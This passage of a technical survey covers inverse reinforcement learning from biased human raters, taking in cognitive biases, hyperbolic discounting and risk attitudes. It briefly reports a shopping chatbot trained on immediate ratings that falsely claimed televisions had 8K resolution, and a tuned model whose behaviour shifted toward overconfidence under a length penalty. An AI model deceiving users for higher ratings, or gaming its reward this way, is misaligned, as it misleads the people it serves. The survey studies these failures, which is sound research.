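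No fixed β can meet this condition, because a fixed β gives all four labels the same weight. When 75% of the labels are biased, the biased answer therefore gets the higher reward, and after tuning, the language model gives that answer almost all the time. Equal numbers of biased and correct labels produce a tie, which fits the 47.9% in the table.

The same argument explains another of Horter and colleagues' results. On BRU, they tried a β that depended only on how likely the question was to provoke bias, not on which answer the rater chose. The tuned model was right 9.4% of the time, no better than with a fixed β. Basing β only on the judge's score for the chosen answer raised accuracy to 54.6%. Lowering β for questions that are hard or likely to provoke bias doesn't help if it weakens the correct and biased labels equally.

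The new information therefore comes from the judge. On CogBias, the judge was a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. It identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time, after Horter and colleagues reversed its scores for the types of bias on which it was usually wrong. They found those types using 20 labelled examples of each bias. They also used labelled data to choose k and θ.

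The benefit of adjusting β depended heavily on the type of bias. For the 21 types on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most one point.

Horter and colleagues argue that their method tolerates a noisy judge. They added random errors to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and found that the average gap in β between correct and biased labels was still larger when the judge was right than when it was wrong. But they only recalculated the coefficients, and did not retrain the models or check for the threefold difference in β that these labels require. If the judge gives the correct answer a D of 0.1 and the biased one a D of 0.3, it ranks them correctly, but the coefficients are 1.00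 and 0.95, so the biased majority still wins.

Horter and colleagues didn't report how well training on the judge's verdicts alone would work, so it isn't clear how much the simulated raters' labels contributed. When each problem has one correct answer and one biased answer, identifying the biased answer also identifies the correct one, so a developer could train on the verdicts and ignore the raters.

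The experiment also guaranteed that some raters had chosen the correct answer to every question. A coefficient between 0 and 1 can discount a biased label but can't reverse it. If all the raters had answered the Linda problem incorrectly, setting their β close to zero would have left the learner with little more than its prior. To learn the right answer from those choices, it would need a negative β or a model of how the bias works.

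Discounting choices after seeing them can introduce a new bias. Suppose a longer answer is better by 1, and its length adds 2 to its appeal. Raters choose it 95% of the time. A judge that flags every choice of a longer answer would discard those correct choices and keep the 5% that were wrong. The judge has to determine whether length misled the rater in this comparison, which is much harder than noticing that the chosen answer is long.

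Judges can have such biases too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tested reward models and language-model evaluators, reports an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. In *Cheems*, GPT-4o generally favoured whichever answer came later. Horter and colleagues guarded against order bias on CogBias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but this does not correct a shared preference for long answers.

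### Removing a bias from the reward

Developers who know which feature misleads raters can instead subtract its effect from the learned reward. In the length example, subtracting 2 from the longer answer's reward would restore the correct ranking. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) shows that removing one bias can make a model exploit another.

Lamparth and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible. They attribute the change to optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence. Part of the explanation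 may simply be that caveats make answers longer, so the penalty lowers the reward for including them.

A standard test of the reward model could miss this, because it scores a fixed set of answers, whereas the tuned model produces different answers once the reward changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a switch to another bias and an overcorrection can all get identical scores on a fixed set, even if the tester knows the true reward. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the correction had succeeded. They recommend testing the answers the tuned model produces, and tracking length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness.

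### Who decides what counts as a bias?

Correcting raters' choices can be criticized as paternalistic, because the developer replaces people's stated preferences with a language model's estimate of what they really meant. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that a language model shouldn't inherit the mental shortcuts that help people decide quickly, particularly as its users may accept its answers without much questioning.

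The reply is convincing for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine which answer is right, but weaker for matters of taste. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, because people often value detail and sometimes ask for it. Some of the extra appeal of a long answer may therefore belong in g, the true gap, rather than in b. Comparisons can't separate g from b because they reveal only the sum.

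A narrower definition of bias avoids some of the difficulty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics questions, whose answers can vary in length without becoming less correct. It requires only that length not change the reward when correctness stays the same. By this standard, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalised them. The definition works because the correctness of a mathematical answer doesn't depend on the raters.

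On some questions, people may have no settled preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who twice scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other. They suggest that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. Neither score is clearly a mistake, and a judge that discounted one would be choosing between two views the person had held.

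## Raters who give too little weight to the future

Someone who smokes every day may sincerely wish to quit. A learner that treats mistakes as random noise will infer from the daily smoking that this person values smoking more than health. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the smoker as an example of a systematic bias, which arises here because the pleasure is immediate and the harm comes later.

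### Four ways to weigh a delayed reward

A discount function gives the weight of a reward that arrives after a delay of t.

- **Exponential discounting**, the standard rule, multiplies the reward by γ^t.
- **A discount factor that is too low** follows the same formula, but γ is smaller than the person would endorse on reflection. Ghosal and colleagues simulated myopia this way.
- **A short planning horizon** gives full weight to everything within a fixed number of steps and no weight to anything beyond.
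- **Hyperbolic discounting** divides the reward r by 1 + kt, so its value is r/(1 + kt). The value drops steeply at first and then levels off, and a larger k means more impatience.

The table shows how four raters choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes two days later.

| Rater | 50 now or 100 in 2 days | 50 in 10 days or 100 in 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 50 against 98: takes 100 | 45 against 89: takes 100 |
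| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 50 against 25: takes 50 | 0.05 against 0.02: takes 50 |
| Horizon of 11 days | 50 against 100: takes 100 | 50 against 0: takes 50 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 50 against 33: takes 50 | 4.5 against 7.7: takes 100 |

The hyperbolic rater's preference reverses over time. Ten days ahead, this rater plans to wait for the 100, but switches to the 50 if allowed to reconsider when it is less than a day away. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022), such reversals are why a hyperbolic curve often describes people better than an exponential one.

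Exponential discounters never reverse their preference between two rewards as time passes. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the relative weight they give to the rewards depends only on the time between them, not on how far away both are. No other discount function guarantees consistency over time, a result that *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) traces to a 1955 paper by Strotz.

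### What a learner that assumes patience concludes

Suppose a learner doesn't know that reward A is worth 50 and reward B is worth 100. The hyperbolic rater answers each question 100 times, following the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 applied to the discounted values. The rater chooses A practically every time when A is available now, but chooses B about 96 times when both rewards are at least ten days away.

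A learner that assumes no discounting treats these as 200 answers to the same question. B wins 96 of them, so at β = 1 the learner infers that the two are about equally good, with A better by 0.08. In fact B is better by 50. In a calibration task, the learner would estimate β at about −0.002 and conclude that the rater chooses at random. Either way, it predicts a nearly even split on both questions, although the rater answers each one very consistently.

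Lowering the learner's γ doesn't help. With a positive β, an exponential model must favour the same option in both questions.

A learner that uses the hyperbolic formula with k = 1 can account for both choices. If we ignore the noise, choosing A now implies that B is worth less than 3 times as much as A, and choosing B ten days ahead implies that B is worth at least 1.18 times as much. The true ratio, 2, is within this range. Questions with other delays would narrow the range.

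The learner can even work out k if it finds two questions on which the rater is evenly split. This rater is evenly split between A now and B tomorrow, and also between A tomorrow and B in three days. R is the ratio of B's reward to A's.

1. The even split between A now and B tomorrow means that R = 1 + k.
2. The even split between A tomorrow and B in three days means that R = (1 + 3k)/(1 + k).
3. Combining them gives (1 + k)² = 1 + 3k, which simplifies to k² = k.

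So k is 1 and R is 2. The other solution, k = 0, would make the rater indifferent at every delay, which the earlier answers rule out.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

A rater whose preferences will change may or may not see the change coming. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

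−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person is at the gym, though, exercising has a value of −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home has a value of 0.

A naive planner assumes that future choices will follow today's preferences. This person buys the membership and then goes home without exercising. A sophisticated planner predicts the change of mind and never buys the membership. (Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute planner, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.)

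Without discounting, the full plan is worth 13. A learner that assumes both planners are patient would have to treat the naive planner's failure to use the membership as a random mistake. It would take the sophisticated planner's refusal to join as evidence that exercise isn't worth the effort.

### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues built a learner that considers both kinds of planner. In their formula, the value of taking action a in state s, at a delay of d from the present, is

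V(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of V(s′, a′, d + 1),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. When the person actually acts, d is 0, and the choice follows the Boltzmann rule. A naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, while a sophisticated planner predicts it using a delay of 0, because that is how the choice will look when the time comes.

The learner starts with a uniform prior over the rewards, the discount rate k, the amount of noise, the type of planner (including a planner that doesn't discount) and the person's beliefs about which places are open. It then calculates a joint posterior from a few walks around a small grid of restaurants. Each restaurant has an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a donut shop can be tempting up close even if a vegetarian café is better overall.

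Alice takes the shortest route toward the café but goes into a donut shop on the way. The learner infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must prefer the café, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not enough to resist the donuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop. She may be a sophisticated planner avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

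One person took three walks, choosing donuts twice and the café once. A learner that allowed for time inconsistency assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, and a higher probability when the prior made high noise less likely. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 subjects had seen earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 subjects without this background wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation below the other two.

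For the three walks, 54% of 50 subjects inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues present this as a majority that matches the model's 59%, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 points. But 7 points is the standard error for 50 people, so the 95% interval should run from about 40% to 68%. The result shows that many people don't simply count visits, but it doesn't show that most would infer a preference for the café. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because 59% is the probability the model assigns to that preference, while 54% is the share of subjects who inferred it, however sure each was.

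Agreement with human judges is indirect evidence that the inferred rewards are right, because the walkers were fictional and had no real preferences to compare against. Evans and colleagues list a better standard than human judgement and more realistic tasks as priorities.

### One person with two reward functions

Preferences can reverse even without hyperbolic discounting. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2, both of which discount exponentially. For example, system 1 gives a donut a reward of 1 and a kale smoothie 0. System 2, whose rewards reflect a diet, gives the donut −1 and the smoothie 1. System 2 makes the decision, but overruling system 1 incurs a penalty of ψ times the reward that system 1 gives up.

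If the snack is for now, kale has a value of 1 − ψ and the donut a value of −1, so the person picks kale if ψ is at most 2. If it is for tomorrow, system 1's loss is discounted more than system 2's gain. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit on ψ rises to 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 therefore eats a donut today but orders kale for tomorrow.

Peysakhovich simulated such people in a gridworld and gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning method their true discount factors and plenty of data. The method inferred a reward for eating donuts, because anyone who started near the donut ate it. An assistant that relied on this reward would offer a donut to someone who would be better off with nothing by system 2's standards.

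A learner with the right two-system model correctly inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. A learner that wrongly assumed system 1 doesn't anticipate system 2's future restraint made the same error as the standard method, but one that wrongly assumed it does still inferred the right order of preferences.

The two-system model also defines the person's true preferences as those of system 2. With hyperbolic discounting, the analyst has to decide whether to count the person's preferences when making a plan or when abandoning it. But the authority given to system 2 is an assumption of the model. Some people may enjoy donuts wholeheartedly and see the diet as something other people want for them.

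### What choices leave open

Even with an exact model of how a rater discounts future rewards, a learner may be unable to infer what a more patient version of that rater should do. Suppose a rater with k = 1 can either rest, for a reward of 0, or start an activity that gives one reward today and another tomorrow.

| What the activity is like | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Value to the rater | Total without discounting |
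|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work that pays off | −4 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Fun with a hangover | 6 | −10 | 1 | −4 |

At β = 1, the rater starts the activity 73% of the time in both cases. A patient planner would recommend the hard work and advise against the activity that causes a hangover, but an observer can't tell the two cases apart from this rater's choices. Observing tomorrow's choices may not help either, because adding 20 to all of tomorrow's rewards and subtracting 10 from today's reward for starting leaves every choice probability the same.

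Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated Boltzmann raters, the rater's complete policy determines the reward only up to changes that raise or lower the value of all the actions in a state by the same amount. These changes are the counterpart of potential shaping. They are harmless if the learner only has to reproduce the rater's behaviour, but they matter if it plans with a different discount function. Skalse and Abate also prove that, in nearly every environment where tasks are sure to end, any reward has an alternative that leads to the same choices by the rater but a different best policy for a planner that discounts exponentially.

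The exception is a planner whose γ equals the weight that the rater gives to the next step, which is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic rater. Even this γ fails in some longer tasks. The theorem also covers a rater with γ = 0.5 and a planner with γ = 0.99, so the difficulty comes from the difference in discounting and does not require a hyperbolic rater. Assuming the wrong discount factor for the rater causes further errors, which a later section covers.

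The learner in the example with A and B avoided this problem because its data included the same two rewards at several delays and waiting was known to have no reward of its own. Similarly, if one of tomorrow's options were known to have a reward of 0, the learner could infer the rewards of the others from the rater's choices tomorrow.

### Is the hyperbolic model worth the trouble?

Planning with hyperbolic discounting is slow, because standard methods rely on preferences that stay consistent over time. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an exponential model could be used instead. The paper studies a program that decides when to nudge a person towards a distant goal, such as physical therapy, and derives a replacement discount factor of γ = 1/(1 + k).

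For k = 1, that is 0.5, so the replacement gives rewards one, two and three steps away weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13, while the hyperbolic weights are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. The replacement therefore exaggerates the person's short-sightedness. Moore and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a program that uses the replacement always nudges the person when they need it.

They then ran simulations in which the program had to learn how actions lead to new states. The exponential model earned more reward than the hyperbolic one, even though the simulated people discounted the future hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted the values people gave to actions more accurately, but its remaining errors led to more missed nudges. When the hyperbolic model was given the true rules of the environment, it performed as well as a program with complete information.

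This result probably doesn't carry over to reward inference, and Moore and colleagues leave that question open. Exaggerating impatience is a fairly safe error for their program because an unnecessary nudge is a small annoyance, but a reward learner that makes the same error can badly misjudge the reward. In the example with A and B, assuming γ = 0.5 brings the contradiction back, because choosing A now implies that B is worth less than 4 times as much as A, while choosing B ten days ahead implies that it is worth more than that. The simulations also left out preference reversals and gave the program each person's k.

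### When a patient person looks impatient

Someone can seem to discount the future without caring about it any less. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), Gabaix and Laibson consider people who are perfectly patient but find distant rewards hard to predict.

1. The person imagines a reward t days away and gets an unbiased but noisy impression of it. The variance of the error is σ²t, so it grows with the delay.
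2. The person also knows that rewards of this kind average 0 and have a variance of v.
3. The best estimate uses the same shrinkage formula as PEBS, which here multiplies the noisy impression by v/(v + σ²t).
4. With α = σ²/v, that multiplier is 1/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic formula with α in place of k.

If α = 1, a reward of 100 in two days seems worth 33 on average, as it does to the hyperbolic rater. The person's choices vary because their impressions of the rewards vary. If rewards of this kind have a standard deviation of 50, the person chooses 50 now over 100 in two days 76% of the time, but prefers the 50 only 44% of the time when asked ten days ahead.

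This noise has a lasting effect on choices, unlike the errors of perception behind the Boltzmann rule, which a rater takes at face value. The noise itself averages out, but the shrinkage it causes does not.

Gabaix and Laibson show how this could mislead a "confused social scientist" who analyses such choices with a standard statistical model. The scientist would estimate a discount function of 1/(1 + αt), although the person choosing doesn't discount at all.

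Willingness to pay for commitment can sometimes distinguish the explanations. A sophisticated hyperbolic planner might pay to have the tempting option removed, but Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecaster never would. A naive hyperbolic planner wouldn't pay either, so unwillingness to pay is consistent with both explanations.

Better evidence comes from changing how well people can foresee the future. If the cause is poor foresight, then experience, information and time to think should make people more patient. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which people divided work between now and later more patiently after they had an hour to think about it. They also cite a study of monkeys that seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a similar task that resembled foraging. These findings suggest that foresight matters, though they don't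 rule out that people are impatient as well.

Risk is another possible cause. Schultheis and colleagues describe a person who thinks a reward may disappear but doesn't know how high the daily risk is. Averaging over the possible risks can produce the same hyperbolic curve. With k = 1, this person would answer both original questions as the hyperbolic rater does. But if both rewards were still available after ten days, the person would conclude that the risk was probably low. The 100 would then be worth 100 × 11/13, or about 85, and the person would still choose it, while a naive hyperbolic rater would switch to the 50.

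Schultheis and colleagues also developed a method to estimate the discount function from decisions, but tested it only on two simulated problems. Knowing the discount function would still leave it uncertain why the person discounts, and the reason affects how a learner should plan. The learner should ignore the discounting if the person forecasts badly and it can forecast better, but it should allow for the same risk as the person if the rewards really might disappear.

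### Ratings before and after the consequences

People usually rate a chatbot's advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this timing on chatbots that advise shoppers. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as discovering whether a television had the required resolution. A larger language model simulated the raters during training.

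As training on immediate ratings progressed, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly stated that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, talked to one of the chatbots and decided whether to buy something. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The purchase score was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that failed the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

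| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before the outcome, so these ratings did not show that one chatbot was leading people to bad purchases.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss important consequences, but not that raters discount the future. The shoppers learned the outcome within the same session, and a perfectly patient person who believed the false claim about the television would also have given a high rating. Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to the chatbot's influence on people's predictions. The problem also differs from Gabaix and Laibson's unbiased forecasting errors, because training on immediate ratings rewards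 the chatbot for making people too optimistic.

Hindsight removes that incentive if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. An inaccurate simulation then wouldn't reward the chatbot for deception, but if the simulator consistently left out some kind of harm, the chatbot would still learn to overlook it.

An experimenter could test whether raters of AI answers also discount the future by telling them accurately what each answer would lead to and varying only when the consequences arrive. If ratings still fell as the benefits moved further away, false predictions could not explain the drop. The same raters could then compare pairs of answers whose benefits were all some months away, to show whether their preferences reverse, as they would under hyperbolic discounting.

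## Raters who avoid risk or losses

Many people would take 40 euros for certain over an even chance of winning 100, although the gamble pays 50 on average. A learner that models raters as maximising their average winnings has to treat this choice as a mistake. Economists explain the choice in other ways, and each explanation leads to a different rater model.

### Three attitudes to risk

**Risk aversion** means accepting a lower average payoff in return for more certainty. The usual model converts each amount x into a utility u(x) and averages the utilities. A person is risk-averse if u is concave, so that each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. With

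u(x) = √x,

the sure 40 has a utility of 6.3 and the gamble has a utility of 5, which is half of √100.

**Loss aversion** means giving losses more weight than gains of the same size. In a simple version, the value of a change x is

v(x) = x for gains and L·x for losses, with L greater than 1.

Suppose a person with L = 2 receives a gift of 60, comes to think of it as their own, and is then offered an even chance of winning 100 or losing 60. They refuse, because they value the gamble at 50 − 60 = −10. Now suppose they receive no gift and are instead offered a choice between 60 for certain and an even chance of 160 or nothing. They see every outcome as a gain or no change, so they take the gamble, which they value at 80. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases.

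**Probability weighting** means acting as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, and very likely outcomes less so. A common formula gives a probability p the weight

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c), with c between 0 and 1.

At c = 0.6, a 5% chance counts as 13% and a 95% chance as 78%. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, combines probability weighting with loss aversion and a curved value function.

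Some common choices don't fit any utility curve. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe a famous case from the economist Maurice Allais:

| Bet | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. C and D are A and B with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. This changes the average utility of both bets by the same amount, so anyone who chooses by average utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Probability weighting can explain the reversal. At c = 0.6, lowering the chance of winning something from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by 9 percentage points, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces the weight by only 1. A person who values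 $5 million at 1.3 times $1 million would then make both common choices.

All three attitudes differ from the optimism and pessimism that Ghosal and colleagues simulated, which are false beliefs about the odds. A pessimist who turns down the even chance of 100 may accept it after learning the true odds, but a risk-averse person already knows them. Probability weighting looks more like a false belief, but it gives extra weight to both rare gains and rare losses, whereas an optimist exaggerates only the chances of good outcomes.

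### What a risk-neutral learner concludes

Suppose a rater with square-root utility always takes the sure 40 over the gamble. A risk-neutral learner that is given the amounts and treats them as rewards calculates a reward gap of 10 in favour of the gamble. The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of choosing the 40 as 1/(1 + exp(10β)), which is below a half for every positive β. If β cannot be negative, the best fit is β = 0, which models a perfectly consistent rater as choosing at random. Allowing negative values of β makes the predictions worse, because the fitted model would then predict that the rater prefers a sure 40 to a sure 60.

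If the learner doesn't know the value of the large prize, it makes a different error. It infers that half the prize is worth less than 40, so the whole prize must be worth less than 80. A learner that knew about the square root would infer the looser but correct limit of 160.

Both errors come from treating the amounts as the rater's rewards. A learner that can choose a reward for each amount could assign a reward of 6.3 to 40 and 10 to 100. The rater would then be maximising average reward, so concave utility needn't be a bias. The Allais choices can't be explained this way, because no set of rewards fits them.

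### Inferring attitudes to risk from driving

Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, used a more general model than a utility curve. They assume that a person considers a whole set P of possible probabilities and judges each action by its worst average cost:

perceived cost = the maximum, over all p in P, of the average cost under p.

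If P contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If P contains every possible probability, the person prepares for the worst case.

A set of probabilities can also explain the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour wins, which no single belief about the second urn can justify. But if they think the second urn's share of red could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, their worst-case chance of winning from it is 40% with either colour, compared with 50% from the first urn.

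In the experiment, ten people drove a simulated car behind an erratic leader that chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. They had to follow closely without overtaking. The method separated their costs from their attitudes to risk in two steps:

1. Just after the leader chooses a manoeuvre, the driver knows what it will do until the next one. The driver's reaction involves no risk, so it reveals the costs.
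2. Just before the next manoeuvre, the driver has to prepare for several possibilities. Given the costs, how far the driver pulls back rules out some sets of probabilities.

With one minute of training data per person, the method predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten drivers, by up to about 30%. But for one driver, its error was twice that of the risk-neutral model, because the inferred set included almost every probability. The two models had nearly the same average error over all ten drivers, at 5.9 and 6.0.

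*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended the study with a more realistic simulator. It again tested ten people, and this time the risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all of them, by 3% to 22% and by 11% on average. The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader and acted as if the leader would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. Both models inferred nearly the same costs for this driver, but the risk-sensitive one predicted the driver's behaviour much better. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs can't replace a model of risk.

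Neither study told drivers how likely each manoeuvre was. The cautious driver may therefore have overestimated the chance of braking, which would be pessimism rather than risk aversion. A learner could test this by giving the driver the true probabilities.

### Learning a utility curve

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) infers the parameters of a value function based on prospect theory. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Lazzati and Metelli learn a utility curve of any increasing shape, assuming the learner already knows the reward. They apply the curve to the total reward a person collects, so a choice can depend on how much the person has already collected. The square-root rater takes the sure 40 when starting from nothing, but gambles after collecting 1,000, because the gamble then has an average utility of 32.4, against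 32.2 for the sure 40. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the choice depends only on the current state.

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small task with money as the reward, and 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already collected. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, but it shows that the pattern occurs in people as well as in theory.

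A few choices reveal little about the curve. Choosing a sure 40 over an even chance of 100 is consistent with u(x) = x^a for any positive exponent a below 0.76. If the sure amount were 30, a rater with an exponent of 0.5 would still take it, but one with 0.7 would gamble. Lazzati and Metelli prove that curves which fit the same behaviour in one environment can recommend different actions in another. Knowing the best actions in every possible environment would identify the curve. When outcomes are certain, the curve has no effect on which action is best.

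### Robots that expect people to avoid risk

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a robot works better with people if it models them using cumulative prospect theory. The risk-aware model applies the Boltzmann rule to values from that theory, while the comparison model applies the same rule to average rewards.

In the first study, 30 people imagined driving towards a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and incur a different fine. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was better on average. The risk-aware model fitted these choices much better than the standard one. When the chance was 95% and stopping was better, the two models fitted about equally well. People chose the better option in 93% of trials where the two options had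 very different average rewards, so attitudes to risk seem to matter most in close decisions.

In the second study, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot with the risk-aware model got in their way less, and they finished faster.

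The laboratory result is good evidence that the model is useful for this task, but the case for risk aversion is weaker. The two towers' average scores differed by only one point, and someone who put the unstable tower's chance of success at 19% instead of 20% would have been right to build the stable one. The online participants had to judge that chance from five videos. The model's better fit is also unsurprising, because Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same choices they used to compare them, and the standard model can't predict that most people will choose the worse option.

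In an appendix, Kwon and colleagues tested both models on separate data. They fitted the models to how each of 17 people played one maze game, then predicted that person's moves in another. The risk-aware model predicted better overall. In the second maze, 12 people passed up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25. But 15 people accepted about 0.9 points to avoid a route that offered 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10, even though the riskier route was better on average.

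Probability weighting can explain both choices. If a 5% chance counts as 13%, the chance of 25 points seems worth 3.4, and the risk of losing 10 seems as bad as a sure loss of 1.3. An optimist would have taken both gambles and a pessimist neither. But the players had only two minutes per game, so some of these choices may have come from rough arithmetic.

Kwon and colleagues gave the robot the rewards and the probabilities, so the experiments don't show that a learner could infer unknown rewards this way. They also warn that the extra parameters could cause overfitting when data are scarce.

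### Noise that looks like risk aversion

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list, a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery in which the riskier one gradually improves. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a well-known list of ten choices by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, in which a risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times. Between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the size of the payoffs and whether they were real.

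Mistakes can distort this measure. Suppose a person would make n safe choices out of ten without mistakes, but on each question has a probability e of picking at random. The average number of safe choices is then

n + (5 − n)·e.

Mistakes push people's average number of safe choices towards the middle of the list. With e = 0.4, someone who should make 2 safe choices makes 3.2 on average and seems more cautious than they are. Someone who should make 7 makes 6.2 and seems bolder than they are.

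Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, used this effect to re-examine earlier findings that people who score lower on intelligence tests are more risk-averse. They gave Danish adults two price lists. A risk-neutral person would make 2 safe choices on the first list and 5 on the second. A moderately risk-averse person would make more than 5 on the second.

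In their 2013 working paper, Andersson and colleagues report that higher test scores went with fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.07 among 1,756 people) and more safe choices on the second (0.11 among 1,142). The pattern held among people who completed both lists, so a real difference in attitudes to risk can't explain it. In a model that let both noise and risk aversion vary with test scores, only noise did so significantly. Some personality traits still predicted risk aversion, which suggests that the measure isn't all noise.

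A reward learner that assumes one β for everyone could make the same mistake, attributing a careless rater's errors to caution or boldness depending on which questions the rater was asked.

### Risk aversion that looks like noise

Even with a separate β for each rater, the Boltzmann rule can misrepresent risk aversion. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that in the standard logit model, which applies the Boltzmann rule to utilities, greater risk aversion can make a person more likely to choose the riskier option.

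Their example is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble with a 10% chance of paying $60 and a 90% chance of paying $1. The utility of an amount x is x^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more risk aversion. Without noise, anyone with ω above about 0.19 would take the $5. The table gives the probability of choosing the gamble when the noise affects the utilities (with β = 1) and when it affects ω instead.

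| Risk aversion ω | Noise in the utilities | Noise in ω |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.19 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 36% |
| 2 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 44% | 1% |

In the middle column, the probability falls until ω reaches 0.75, then rises because a high ω brings the utilities closer together. At ω = 5, $5 and $60 have almost the same utility, and both are only 0.25 above the utility of $1. Noise of a fixed size then overwhelms the differences, so an extremely cautious person seems to choose at random.

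A learner that uses this model can't tell some raters apart. If a rater takes the gamble 33% of the time, ω could be 2 or about 0.32. Kwon and colleagues' model has the same weakness if β is fixed and every outcome is a positive amount, because making its value function more curved also brings the values closer together.

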